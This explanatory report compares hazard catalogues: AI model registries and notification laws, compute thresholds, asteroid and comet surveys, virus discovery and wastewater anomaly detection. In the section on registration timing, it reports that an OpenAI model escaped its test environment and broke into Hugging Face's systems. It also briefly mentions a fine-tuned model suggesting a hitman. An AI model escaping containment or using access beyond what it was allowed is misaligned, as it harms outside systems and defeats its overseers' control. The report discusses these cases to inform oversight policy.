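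Researchers can reasonably choose not to look for a hazard when the knowledge would help attackers, defenders could do little with it, and others are unlikely to find it soon. They have to decide before they get a result, because they cannot unlearn it. They can also skip a single step of the research. For example, a team could survey animal viruses and teach people how to avoid infection, but leave out the experiments that would show which virus could cause a pandemic.

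## Registering large AI training runs and models

Governments have to rely on developers to declare their AI models, because companies build the most capable ones in private and governments can't search for them the way astronomers search for asteroids. Several governments have rules about declaring models, but only some of the rules produce a list.

### What the proposals would record

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers confidentially tell the government the size of their largest models, how and on what data they trained them, and what they knew the models could do. Developers would not hand over the models themselves. The threshold for registration would be slightly above GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and using an unregistered model above that threshold would be illegal.

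Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the threshold marked the point beyond which governments knew almost nothing about the models. It was not an estimate of where danger begins. Hadfield compares registration to the land maps and official surnames that early states introduced to collect taxes. A surname doesn't show who will commit a crime, but it helps officials find the culprit afterwards.

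McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked out the details of a registry. Besides a model's size, compute and test results, an entry would describe its training data, its hardware, how it is protected against theft, and how the developer watches for problems after release. Developers would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard.

In their example, a model belongs on the registry if it passes any one of four thresholds. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from.)

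- Its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- Its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
- It uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time while running.
- Its training used at least 10²³ FLOP, and it either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject, such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, or has shown that it makes such work easier.

One entry could cover a family of similar models. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the best earlier one by about 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous ability. Developers would check their entries twice a year and start a new family after two years.

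### Before training or before release

The US government came closest to listing training runs before they happened. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report ongoing and planned training of powerful general-purpose models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A draft rule from September 2024 would have required quarterly reports, including plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the draft rule never took effect.

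McKernon and colleagues chose a later point, just before public release, because a developer can't report test results for a model that doesn't exist yet, and many experimental models never reach the public. They also thought that quarterly reports would put constant pressure on companies without adding much information about safety.

Using the later date loses a lot of time. Suppose a developer starts training a model on 1 January, starts using it inside the company on 1 May and releases it on 1 September. The rules applied to this example are real or proposed.

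| Rule | When the government hears | Relative to internal use | Relative to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US draft of 2024: quarterly reports covering the next six months | July to October of the year before | 7–10 months before | 11–14 months before |
| EU: within two weeks of knowing the model will pass the threshold | By mid-January | 3.5 months before | 7.5 months before |
| McKernon and colleagues: before release | By 1 September | Up to 4 months after | Possibly the same day |
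| China: within ten days of release | By 11 September | Up to 4 months after | Up to ten days after |

The EU row assumes the developer knows from the first day how much compute the run will use. That is usually realistic, because a company has to reserve the computers in advance.

These figures are only upper limits on warning time, because learning that a model exists doesn't show what it is going to do.

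A model can also cause harm before it is released. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese news site, notes that OpenAI was still testing the model and did not intend to release it. A registry that lists models at release would never have included it. The analysis also says that OpenAI's staff noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let the training continue. Only people inside the company could see this early sign.

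McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that models could cause harm during testing, and they think governments should eventually follow development as it happens. They proposed starting at release because this requires far fewer staff and much less cooperation. The Hugging Face incident makes that compromise harder to defend for the largest models.

### What the law requires in December 2026

#### The European Union

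The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the current text of the EU's notification rule. A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or after learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add an unreported model if it finds out about one.

The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first list, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one.

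Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that the first request dealt with large-scale risks. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission.

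The rule covers models still in training, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu concludes that it is open to interpretation whether the Act's duties apply to a model its developer never plans to release. If they don't, two companies could train identical models and only the one that planned to release its model would have to report it.

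The EU is also setting up a database of AI systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring or policing. Convergence Analysis, a research group, described it in 2024 as mainly a contact directory. The database records what people use AI for, so a very capable model with no declared high-risk use would not appear in it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (July 2026) gives December 2027 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules.

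#### The United States

Hadfield found no registry specifically for AI in the United States. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking for the federal government to be able to see which frontier models companies use internally and how far those companies have automated their own research (ARI, 2026). A registry could provide this visibility.

Two states require disclosure instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

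A developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

Incident reports can warn other developers about the next incident if officials pass the information on, but they come too late to warn of the incident they cover. Huxiu also describes an Illinois law under which development, as well as release, triggers regulation.

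#### China

China announced its registry in 2021. Convergence Analysis explains that it covers algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and that China later extended it to generative AI. A company files its name, the algorithm's purpose and a self-assessment. Registration does not depend on compute. A Chinese draft standard from 2024 would go beyond registration by requiring a model to answer a set share of test questions "correctly" before it could get a licence.

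The next table sorts these rules by whether they produce a list.

| Rule | What it produces | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU notification above 10²⁵ FLOP | Registry of models | In force |
| EU high-risk database | Registry of uses | Most duties start in December 2027 |
| US order of 2023 | Reports on training runs and large computing clusters | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Published documents, risk summaries and incident reports | In force |
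| New York RAISE Act | Published documents and incident reports | Due in January 2027 |
| China's algorithm filing | Registry of algorithms and AI services | In force |

Only the EU has a registry of models based on how much compute went into them. An official in California could compile a rough list from the published reports, but it would leave out unreleased models.

### Calculating a model's training compute

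For most language models, a simple formula gives the training compute:

$$\text{compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}.$$

To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

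$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This is more than three times the EU's threshold but about a third of California's. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but SB 53 would not cover the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024 was about this size.

The formula also shows why McKernon and colleagues wanted several thresholds. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below their compute threshold, but the model would still go on their list because of the amount of data. Developers have good commercial reasons to build such models, since a smaller model is cheaper to run.

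Compute has to serve as a proxy for danger because nobody can measure danger directly, much as astronomers estimate an asteroid's size from its brightness. But the compute needed for a given ability falls as developers find better training methods, whereas the relation between brightness and size stays the same from year to year.

#### How the threshold drifts

If efficiency improves by a factor of k each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of ten in

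$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln k}\ \text{years}.$$

The table uses this to update the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that McKernon and colleagues suggested in September 2024.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10²⁶ in September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 1 year | 5.6 × 10²³ |

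If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could now match a model that would have just qualified for the 2024 registry while using less compute than even the EU's lower threshold. Model families have the same problem. Over the two years that a family can last, efficiency would grow ninefold, so a new model could use no more compute than an old one and still achieve what would have taken nine times as much at the start.

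The rate of improvement can also change. If the yearly gain rose from threefold to tenfold, a threshold would become outdated about twice as fast, and one based on earlier gains would soon be much too high.

Meanwhile, as computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross any fixed threshold. When the EU chose 10²⁵ FLOP, only a handful of companies trained models with that much compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional and misses smaller ones that would once have been considered exceptional.

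The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, but it has to decide what the list is for. Officials who want to follow the most advanced models should raise the threshold as those models advance. If they want to list every model that can, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, they have to lower it, and the list will get longer every year.

### Does an entry predict harm?

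A model's size, data and compute support a much weaker forecast than an asteroid's recorded positions do, and in this respect a model's entry is more like a virus's. Scaling laws relate these numbers to a model's average performance, but they don't predict whether it will acquire a particular dangerous skill or when somebody will misuse it.

Test results help more, but they show only what the testers looked for. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues concluded that existing tests could check for specific known threats but could not establish that a model was safe. Testers have improved their methods since, but the developer still makes many of the choices. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies decide for themselves what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no one makes them disclose these as decisions. Two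 registry entries could therefore report the same result after very different amounts of testing.

A small change to a model can also make its earlier test results useless. Hadfield describes a public model that researchers trained further on insecure code. It learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also suggested that someone unhappy with their spouse hire a hitman. An all-clear therefore applies only to the version the developer tested, used in roughly the same way as in the tests.

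A registry may be most useful for forecasting when a finding about one model suggests something about others. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can break into well-protected networks. Officials could use the registry to find every other model trained with similar compute, ask whether anyone had tested for the same skill, and warn the developers who had not. Hadfield would let the government suspend a model's registration in such a case.

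### What the entries leave out

A registry also misses much of what happens to a model after its developer fills in the form.

Developers and customers often train a finished model further, which is called fine-tuning. According to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, the guidelines' main criterion for counting a modified model as a new one is whether the change used more than a third of the original compute. For the model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but people can noticeably change a model's behaviour with a tiny fraction of that.

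Distillation is another way to make a capable model without a large training run. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability. Under the EU's guidelines, the compute that went into the large model counts too, according to Technology's Legal Edge. The rule covers distilled models, but to apply it officials still have to know which model the small one came from.

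Models can also do better if they use more compute at run time to spend longer on each problem. Training thresholds don't count this compute. A company could give the same registered model ten times as much compute per question next year, and the model's registry entry would stay the same.

A registry entry also doesn't show how many copies of the model are running. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a copy of the 400-billion-parameter model that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 4 × 10¹³ operations a second. A large computing cluster can theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At a tenth of that rate, it could run 250,000 copies at once. Unlike an asteroid, which can hit the Earth only once, a model with a single registry entry can do many different things at the same time through its copies.

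Hadfield's separate proposal would cover part of this. It would require each AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, to have a registered identity if it did business. Anyone who signed a contract with an agent could then find out who was legally responsible for it, as they can with a company. The proposal would mainly help settle disputes after something goes wrong, and it would apply only to agents that deal openly with other people.

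When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anybody can download and run it. Suspending its registration would stop law-abiding businesses from using it but would not remove copies already downloaded. McKernon and colleagues therefore want the registry to record which parts of a model are public, and they expect models with public parameters may need stricter checks before release.

### Checking declarations against chips and data centres

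Developers may also fail to declare a model, and undeclared training runs are hard to find. But large runs need many chips in one or a few places, and chips are harder to hide than software.

The 2023 US order required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, as well as their training runs. Reaching that capacity with the chips of the time took about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. With cooling, they would use around 140 megawatts, as much electricity as roughly 100,000 American homes. Officials could check the registry against records of chip sales, building permits and grid connections.

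Working at 40% of its theoretical speed, which is realistic for training, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{20}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 29 days. In a year it could complete twelve runs of that size. If its owner had declared two, officials would know how much computing was unaccounted for, and they could ask what it had been doing.

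The explanation might be innocent, because companies use the same chips to answer customers' questions. Records of chips and electricity show how much training was possible, but officials would need logs from inside the data centre to see how much took place. Training can also span several sites or run on computers rented from another company, sometimes in a different country.

Better efficiency weakens this check too. Once 10²⁵ FLOP is enough to train a model that used to need 10²⁶, a cluster a tenth the size can train an equally capable model in the same 29 days. Officials would then have to watch smaller and smaller data centres, and there are many more of those.

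People may turn out to be a better source of information about large training runs than chips. An employee knows when a big run is under way, so a single report could reveal a model no official had heard of. The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations, and another for businesses that build on those companies' models. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

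Hadfield and McKernon would also make customers check that a model is registered. Businesses that use an unregistered model above the threshold would face penalties, just as employers do for hiring someone without permission to work. This should work well for models that companies sell, but it can't reveal a model that its developer uses only internally, because it has no customers.

### The arguments for and against a registry

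Hadfield and colleagues present a registry as a first step that would show governments who is building what and give officials enough experience to write better rules later. Without one, a government that wanted to require safety tests for the largest models would not know which companies to contact. McKernon and colleagues would include emergency phone numbers in the registry, which would be useful if a model were attacking a network outside office hours. Supporters don't claim that a registry would predict disasters.

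These are modest benefits, but they are realistic, and they don't depend on anyone being able to forecast harm from an entry.

The objection that registration is burdensome is weak for the largest developers, because a company that spends tens of millions of euros on a training run can afford to describe it. McKernon and colleagues also limited the entry mostly to information that developers already have. The objection is stronger at lower thresholds, which would bring in universities and small companies without legal departments. The registry will also be little more than an archive unless officials read what they collect.

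Leaks are a more serious problem. A registry would put the secrets of competing companies in one place, including details of their training methods and perhaps the ways their models could be misused. Rivals, foreign governments and criminals would have reasons to break in. McKernon and colleagues would therefore keep nearly everything confidential and let the public check only whether a model is registered.

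That protects developers but prevents outside researchers from checking the entries for mistakes. The EU requires a public list of model names, while California makes companies publish their safety plans but lets them remove trade secrets. A registry could combine these approaches by publishing each model's name, developer and approximate compute, and sharing the technical details only with officials.

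The hardest objection to answer is that registration could give false assurance. To make registration easier to check, McKernon and colleagues suggest a logo that developers of registered models could display, which they compare to the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection. A padlock shows only that the connection is encrypted, and a dishonest shop can have one too. Similarly, the logo would show only that the developer had filled in a form, because registration requires no particular test and sets no safety standard. Many customers would probably think the logo meant that the government had approved the model.

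Suspending registrations could add to this confusion. If officials can take dangerous models off the market this way, people may reasonably assume that the models still on the register are safe. Hadfield's proposal starts out as a simple list, but it would also give the government much of the power of a licensing system. It would need clear rules about when officials may suspend a model and how its developer can appeal. A public page listing a model's tests and who ran them would mislead customers less than a logo.

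## Finding the threats a catalogue leaves out

Some disasters come from threats that were never in the catalogue, and a more thorough search would not have found all of these threats. The table sorts the omissions by cause, because each cause needs a different remedy. A threat can be missed for more than one reason.

| Why the threat is missing | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| It is smaller than the threshold | The Chelyabinsk asteroid of 2013 | Watching for objects on their final approach |
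| Searchers can't see it | Asteroids close to the Sun in the sky | A different kind of telescope in a different place |
| The list doesn't cover its kind | Long-period comets | A separate search and a separate risk estimate |
| It did not exist during the search | The 2009 pandemic influenza virus | Repeated sampling and general defences |
| Nobody has mapped this one yet | The fault under Christchurch | An allowance for unlisted members |

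### Too small for the list

On the morning of 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 19 metres across exploded over the Russian region of Chelyabinsk. Some people went to their windows to look at the flash and were still there when the shock wave arrived. According to official figures in *The orbit and dynamical evolution of the Chelyabinsk object* (2014), the explosion affected more than 7,320 buildings, and 1,613 people asked for medical help, most of them hurt by falling glass. Hospitals admitted 112.

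Even a complete list of asteroids over 140 metres would not have included this one, which had about 1/400 the volume of a 140-metre asteroid. Lowering the threshold enough to include it would add millions of objects to the search.

Stokes and colleagues, in the 2017 update for NASA that supported the 140-metre threshold, considered below what size astronomers should watch for incoming objects instead of cataloguing them. They thought that astronomers could eventually catalogue everything down to about 50 metres, but that 140 metres was the affordable limit for the next 9 to 25 years. The same telescopes would still give some warning of 60–90% of impactors as small as 50 metres. That is well above the 33% in the Rubin Observatory simulation for asteroids of 50 to 140 metres, but Stokes and colleagues were considering new search systems that included space telescopes.

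Astronomers have detected a few small asteroids before they hit the Earth. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* counts 11 since 2008, all between half a metre and ten metres across. Their share of all such impacts is hard to determine because estimates of how often a ten-metre object hits the Earth range from once every two or three years to once every 20 to 40.

### Hidden in the Sun's glare

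The Chelyabinsk asteroid also came from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground can't search because the sky is too bright. *Internet of Spacecraft for Multi-planetary Defense and Prosperity* (2022) cites simulations in which the asteroid spent its last six weeks within 45 degrees of the Sun and was too faint to detect before that. *The orbit of the Chelyabinsk event impactor* (2013), which reconstructed the orbit from amateur and public videos, estimates that the asteroid became bright enough for surveys only a few hours before impact. By then it was probably less than 15 degrees from the Sun, so ground-based surveys would have missed it even if they had been looking for objects that small.

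Some asteroids stay difficult to see for much longer. Venus's co-orbitals are asteroids that take the same time as the planet to circle the Sun. Astronomers knew of 20 in 2025, and all but one had elongated orbits, which can bring them nearer to the Earth. *The invisible threat* (2025) argues that astronomers have found so few on rounder orbits probably because those are harder to detect, and calculates that some of them could also hit the Earth.

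*The dynamically hazardous asteroid 2025 TV10. A new co-orbital asteroid of Venus* (2026) describes the 21st known co-orbital asteroid of Venus. Because it is faint and badly placed, Rubin will be able to see it for only a few days around October 2028 between now and the end of 2036, and observing on more nights with the same telescope would add almost nothing.

A telescope in space can look much closer to the Sun because no air scatters sunlight into its view. NASA's NEO Surveyor will search to within 45 degrees of the Sun, but the Chelyabinsk object would still have been out of view for most of its final six weeks.

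The European Space Agency plans to fill this gap with another infrared telescope, NEOMIR, which would watch a ring of sky close to the Sun. According to ESA's *NEOMIR mission patch* (2025), it should detect objects larger than 20 metres at least three weeks before a possible impact, which is enough time to prepare a city but not to deflect the object. Conversi, Licandro and colleagues (2024) described the mission in *NEOMIR* as being at an early stage of study, with a possible launch in the early 2030s.

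### Comets and objects from other stars

Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, and many take hundreds of thousands. Astronomers can't list them in advance because at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to see. *Long-Period Comets and the Oort Cloud* explains that they arrive at random from every part of the sky, and that telescopes typically detected them about five times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, which gives less than a year's warning.

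Astronomers had somewhat more warning of Comet Siding Spring. They discovered it in January 2013, and in October 2014 it passed about 140,000 km from Mars, well under half the distance between the Earth and the Moon. If it had been heading for the Earth, the same 21 months' notice would have been too little time to design, build and fly a spacecraft to deflect it.

Stokes and colleagues recommended leaving long-period comets out of the next search goal. They estimated that these comets come close to the Earth about a hundredth as often as asteroids do and account for about 1% of the total impact risk. Limited money prevents more harm if it is spent looking for asteroids.

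This was a sensible choice, but the 1% figure is uncertain. In 2017 a team led by James Bauer found about seven times as many long-period comets over a kilometre wide as earlier work had predicted, according to the University of Maryland's *Large, Distant Comets More Common Than Previously Thought*. Shores, Jedicke and colleagues add in *The Impact Risk of Long Period Objects* that inactive objects on similar orbits could easily be ten times as numerous as the active ones. Inactive objects are harder to spot because they lack a bright cloud of gas and dust.

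Comets also strike the Earth faster than asteroids do. An average asteroid hits at about 20 km/s and a long-period comet at about 52 km/s. Energy grows with the square of speed, so the comet carries nearly seven times as much energy per tonne. Some comets are also larger than any near-Earth asteroid, and Weissman (2007), in *The cometary impactor flux at the Earth*, concludes that comets probably cause the most energetic impacts.

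Astronomers could gain warning time by using meteor showers to decide where to look for comets. A comet that has passed near the Earth's orbit before may have left a trail of dust there, which produces a meteor shower whenever the Earth crosses it. The paths of the meteors show roughly what orbit the comet follows, so astronomers can search along it. *How Meteor Showers Can Guide the Search for Long Period Comets* (2024) calculates that this could add about 12 years of warning for the largest comets it considers and just over one year for the smallest. The method can't help with a comet on its first visit, because the comet hasn't yet left a trail.

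#### Interstellar objects

Objects from other star systems pass through the solar system once and leave. Astronomers had found three by November 2026 (Villellas, 2026, *Objeto interestelar*): 'Oumuamua in 2017, Borisov in 2019 and 3I/ATLAS in July 2025. The Rubin Observatory happened to photograph 3I/ATLAS during its trial observations, before anyone knew what it was (AAS Nova, *Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS Through the Eyes of Rubin Observatory*).

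The danger from interstellar objects seems tiny. *The Distribution of Earth-Impacting Interstellar Objects* (Seligman, Marčeta and Peña-Asensio, 2025) cites an estimate that between one and ten of them, roughly 100 metres in size, have hit the Earth since it formed. At the rate used earlier, one every 11,000 years, about 400,000 asteroids over 140 metres would have hit it in the same period.

Three discoveries are a weak basis for any estimate, and Seligman and colleagues stress that nobody knows how many interstellar objects there are of each size. But even if interstellar impacts were a hundred times more common than estimated, they would account for well under 1% of impacts of this size.

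### Threats that arise after the search

In April 2009 American laboratories identified a new influenza virus in two children in California. It was already spreading in Mexico, and it caused a pandemic that killed an estimated 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year.

Influenza viruses carry their genes on eight separate segments. When two strains infect the same cell, the new viruses can contain segments from both. Six segments of the 2009 H1N1 virus came from a strain in North American pigs, and the other two came from pigs in Europe and Asia. Virologists already knew of close relatives of every segment, but nobody had recorded this combination.

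A list of known strains can't easily cover all their possible offspring. Two strains can combine in 256 (2⁸) ways, 254 of which differ from both parents. Ten strains form 45 pairs, so one round of mixing could produce 11,430 new viruses. Most would probably spread poorly, but the list wouldn't show which would spread well.

The 2009 virus may not have been completely new. Gavin Smith and colleagues compared its genes with older samples that year and found that the ancestors of its gene segments had gone unsampled for roughly 9 to 17 years. They suggested that the segments might have mixed in pigs years before the virus reached people. If so, sampling pigs more often might have found it, although someone would still have had to recognise that it was dangerous.

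A survey of animals cannot list a pathogen that someone has yet to make in a laboratory, and its maker would have every reason to hide it. The remaining options are prevention and defences that work against any pathogen.

### The fault under Christchurch

On 22 February 2011 a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck Christchurch, New Zealand, and killed 185 people. It happened on a fault that no geologist had mapped. Geologists usually find active faults by looking for places where past earthquakes have broken the ground, but this fault had left no visible break.

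The city had a hint five months earlier, when a larger earthquake revealed another unknown fault under the plains to the west. Rivers had covered those plains with gravel at the end of the last ice age, burying any older traces of the fault.

New Zealand's scientists knew that their list of faults was incomplete, so they used past earthquakes to estimate how often strong ones occur away from mapped faults, then spread that rate across each region. The national hazard model therefore included some earthquake danger in Christchurch, but much less than in Wellington, which has several known active faults.

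Adding the newly discovered fault to the map did little by itself, because the fault may not produce another large earthquake for thousands of years. Changes to the overall hazard estimate mattered more. In May 2011 the government raised the hazard factor that engineers use to design buildings in Christchurch from 0.22 to 0.30, an increase of more than a third. Scientists also produced a regional forecast that changes over time, because a large earthquake makes others nearby more likely for years. A 2022 revision of the national model raised the estimated hazard across most of the country.

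An allowance for unknown faults is useful because a stronger building resists shaking from any of them. A similar allowance for undiscovered asteroids would help less, because engineers need to know a particular asteroid's orbit to aim a spacecraft at it.

### Are the missing asteroids like the known ones?

An allowance like New Zealand's is reliable only if the unlisted hazards resemble the listed ones. Nugent and colleagues argue that this is true of asteroids, because estimates of how often they hit the Earth have stayed broadly similar for about 80 years. They call undiscovered asteroids "known unknowns" because their orbits are of a familiar kind. An "unknown unknown" would belong to a group that astronomers had overlooked.

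If early astronomers had overlooked a large and dangerous group, better telescopes should have revealed it and raised the estimates. The researchers acknowledge that a bias could have gone unnoticed throughout the history of asteroid discovery. They also make an exception for interstellar objects, which surveys might systematically miss. Only two were known when they wrote, and the discovery of a third since then doesn't settle whether surveys are missing others.

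The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a moderately large hidden group. The estimates that Nugent and colleagues collected differ by a factor of fifty, from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year, so a group that doubled the true rate could easily go unnoticed. Nearly all the surveys behind these estimates observed from the Earth at night, so they share a blind spot near the Sun. Estimates for asteroids over a kilometre have varied more, perhaps because there are so few of them.

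Craters provide a better check, because an asteroid impact leaves one whether or not a telescope could have detected the asteroid. Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission*, consider the long-term impact rate reasonably well understood from craters on the Earth and Moon and from telescope surveys. That rate limits how many dangerous asteroids could remain undiscovered, but it can't show where they are.

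#### A similar check for viruses

Estimates of the number of mammal viruses differ by a factor of forty, so virologists have no stable total to check a catalogue against. But outbreaks can provide a separate check, as craters do for asteroids, because a virus that makes many people ill gets noticed even if nobody had looked for it in animals.

Hendra, Nipah, the first SARS virus, 2009 H1N1, MERS and SARS-CoV-2 are six well-known viruses that emerged in people between 1994 and 2019. The specific viruses were unknown beforehand, but all six belong to the paramyxovirus, coronavirus or influenza families, which scientists had known for decades could infect people. This supports the decision to concentrate virus searches on such families.

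The check is less encouraging at the species level, since four of the six viruses belonged to species that were new to science when they made people ill. The other two, 2009 H1N1 and SARS-CoV-2, were new strains of known species. The check is also biased towards familiar families, because laboratories are best at identifying viruses from families they already test for, and doctors never find the cause of many serious infections. An unfamiliar virus that caused scattered cases could go unrecorded for years.

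### False assurance

On the day of the Chelyabinsk explosion, astronomers were waiting for a different asteroid, about 40 metres long, which they had discovered a year earlier. They had correctly announced that it would miss Earth, but their announcement covered only that asteroid. It passed safely about 16 hours after the Chelyabinsk explosion had injured more than a thousand people.

A high completeness figure can mislead in the same way. Shores and colleagues report that the risk of an unexpected impact by an asteroid over a kilometre wide has fallen by more than 90% in three decades, while the risk from long-period objects has not changed. The next table shows the effect, assuming that comets began with 1% of the total risk, asteroids had the other 99%, and every asteroid astronomers find is harmless.

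| Completeness for asteroids | Original risk that remains | Comets' share of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 9% |
| 95% | 6.0% | 17% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 50% |

As the asteroid list becomes more complete, a larger share of the remaining danger comes from objects it was never meant to include, such as comets. Once the list is 99% complete, further searches for asteroids could remove at most half of the remaining danger. A decision to ignore comets may therefore need to be reconsidered, even if it made sense at the start.

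Completeness is also measured in objects, whereas the public cares about harm. Stokes and colleagues estimated that unforeseen impacts would cause an average of about 180 casualties a year from 2023, with 95% of that risk coming from rare impacts large enough to disrupt the climate. Listing 90% of hazardous objects over 140 metres would reduce the average to fewer than 80. More than two-fifths of the danger could therefore remain when the catalogue is 90% complete, though somebody who hears that percentage might think that only a tenth does.

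The remedy is to report what a catalogue misses along with what it has found. A fair summary of the asteroid catalogue might read: "By 2025 astronomers had found about 45% of near-Earth objects over 140 metres, and none of those has a meaningful chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. They have found far fewer of the smaller ones that could damage a city. They can't list long-period comets in advance, and they often miss asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun." An AI registry needs the same kind of note, because even a full set of test results for registered models doesn't cover undeclared ones.

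The keeper of a list should also publish a record of surprises. After each harmful event, the keeper would note whether the hazard responsible was on the list and, if not, why. Several misses with the same cause would show where to spend the next part of the budget. For Chelyabinsk, the keeper would note two reasons, the object's size and the direction it came from, and lowering the size threshold alone would have fixed only the first.

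## Detecting anomalies without a list of known threats

*Agnostic detection* means looking for signs that something unusual is happening, without a list of what to look for, so it can catch threats that no catalogue includes. A smoke alarm works this way, detecting a fire whether it starts in the toaster or the wiring. But a smoke alarm can't go off until there is smoke, and agnostic detection likewise gives a warning only when a threat is already active or close, which may leave people weeks or hours to respond instead of decades.

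### Signatures and anomalies

Computer security engineers have used both approaches since the 1980s. An antivirus program checks files against a catalogue of *signatures*, distinctive stretches of code from known malicious programs. A match is nearly always right and immediately identifies the malicious program, but a new one has no signature in the catalogue.

In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning described a detector that would learn how each person normally uses a computer and flag anything out of character, such as an accountant copying thousands of files at three in the morning. This kind of anomaly detector can reveal an attack unlike any before it, but it also flags harmless changes in behavior, such as the accountant working late to meet a deadline.

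Laboratories that look for viruses face the same choice. The usual test is PCR, which copies one chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to detect. *Metagenomics*, by the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, compares PCR to using Ctrl-F to find a word in a document. PCR is fast and cheap, but the laboratory has to know which sequence to look for.

### Reading everything in the sewage

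Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, whatever organism it came from. *Viral Metagenomic Next-Generation Sequencing for One Health Discovery and Surveillance* (Russell, Formiconi and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Technicians extract the DNA and RNA, and a machine reads them in millions of short pieces, called reads. Software then discards contamination, joins overlapping reads into longer stretches, and compares these with databases of known organisms.

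Sewage is full of harmless microbes that nobody has described, so a sequence that matches no known organism is weak evidence of a threat by itself. The Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium's *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed using software to compare each sequence's share of the total with past levels at the same site. The software would flag any sequence that was growing exponentially, as a spreading virus does, even if nobody knew beforehand what the sequence was.

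The observatory is now part of SecureBio, which Kevin Esvelt co-founded. An alarm of this kind doesn't show attackers which virus to copy, unlike the experiments Esvelt opposes.

#### What detection costs

Only about one read in 10,000 from city sewage comes from a human virus. Most of the others come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewers. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Predicting Virus Relative Abundance in Wastewater* compares methods by the share of reads a virus would make up if 1% of people were infected. The larger that share, the less sequencing it takes to find the virus.

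Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (*Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, 2025) estimated this share for 11 viruses by combining sequencing data from four studies with estimates of how many people were infected at the time. For SARS-CoV-2, the results differed between studies by a factor of several hundred, so a sensitivity figure from one laboratory can't be generalized to all wastewater sequencing.

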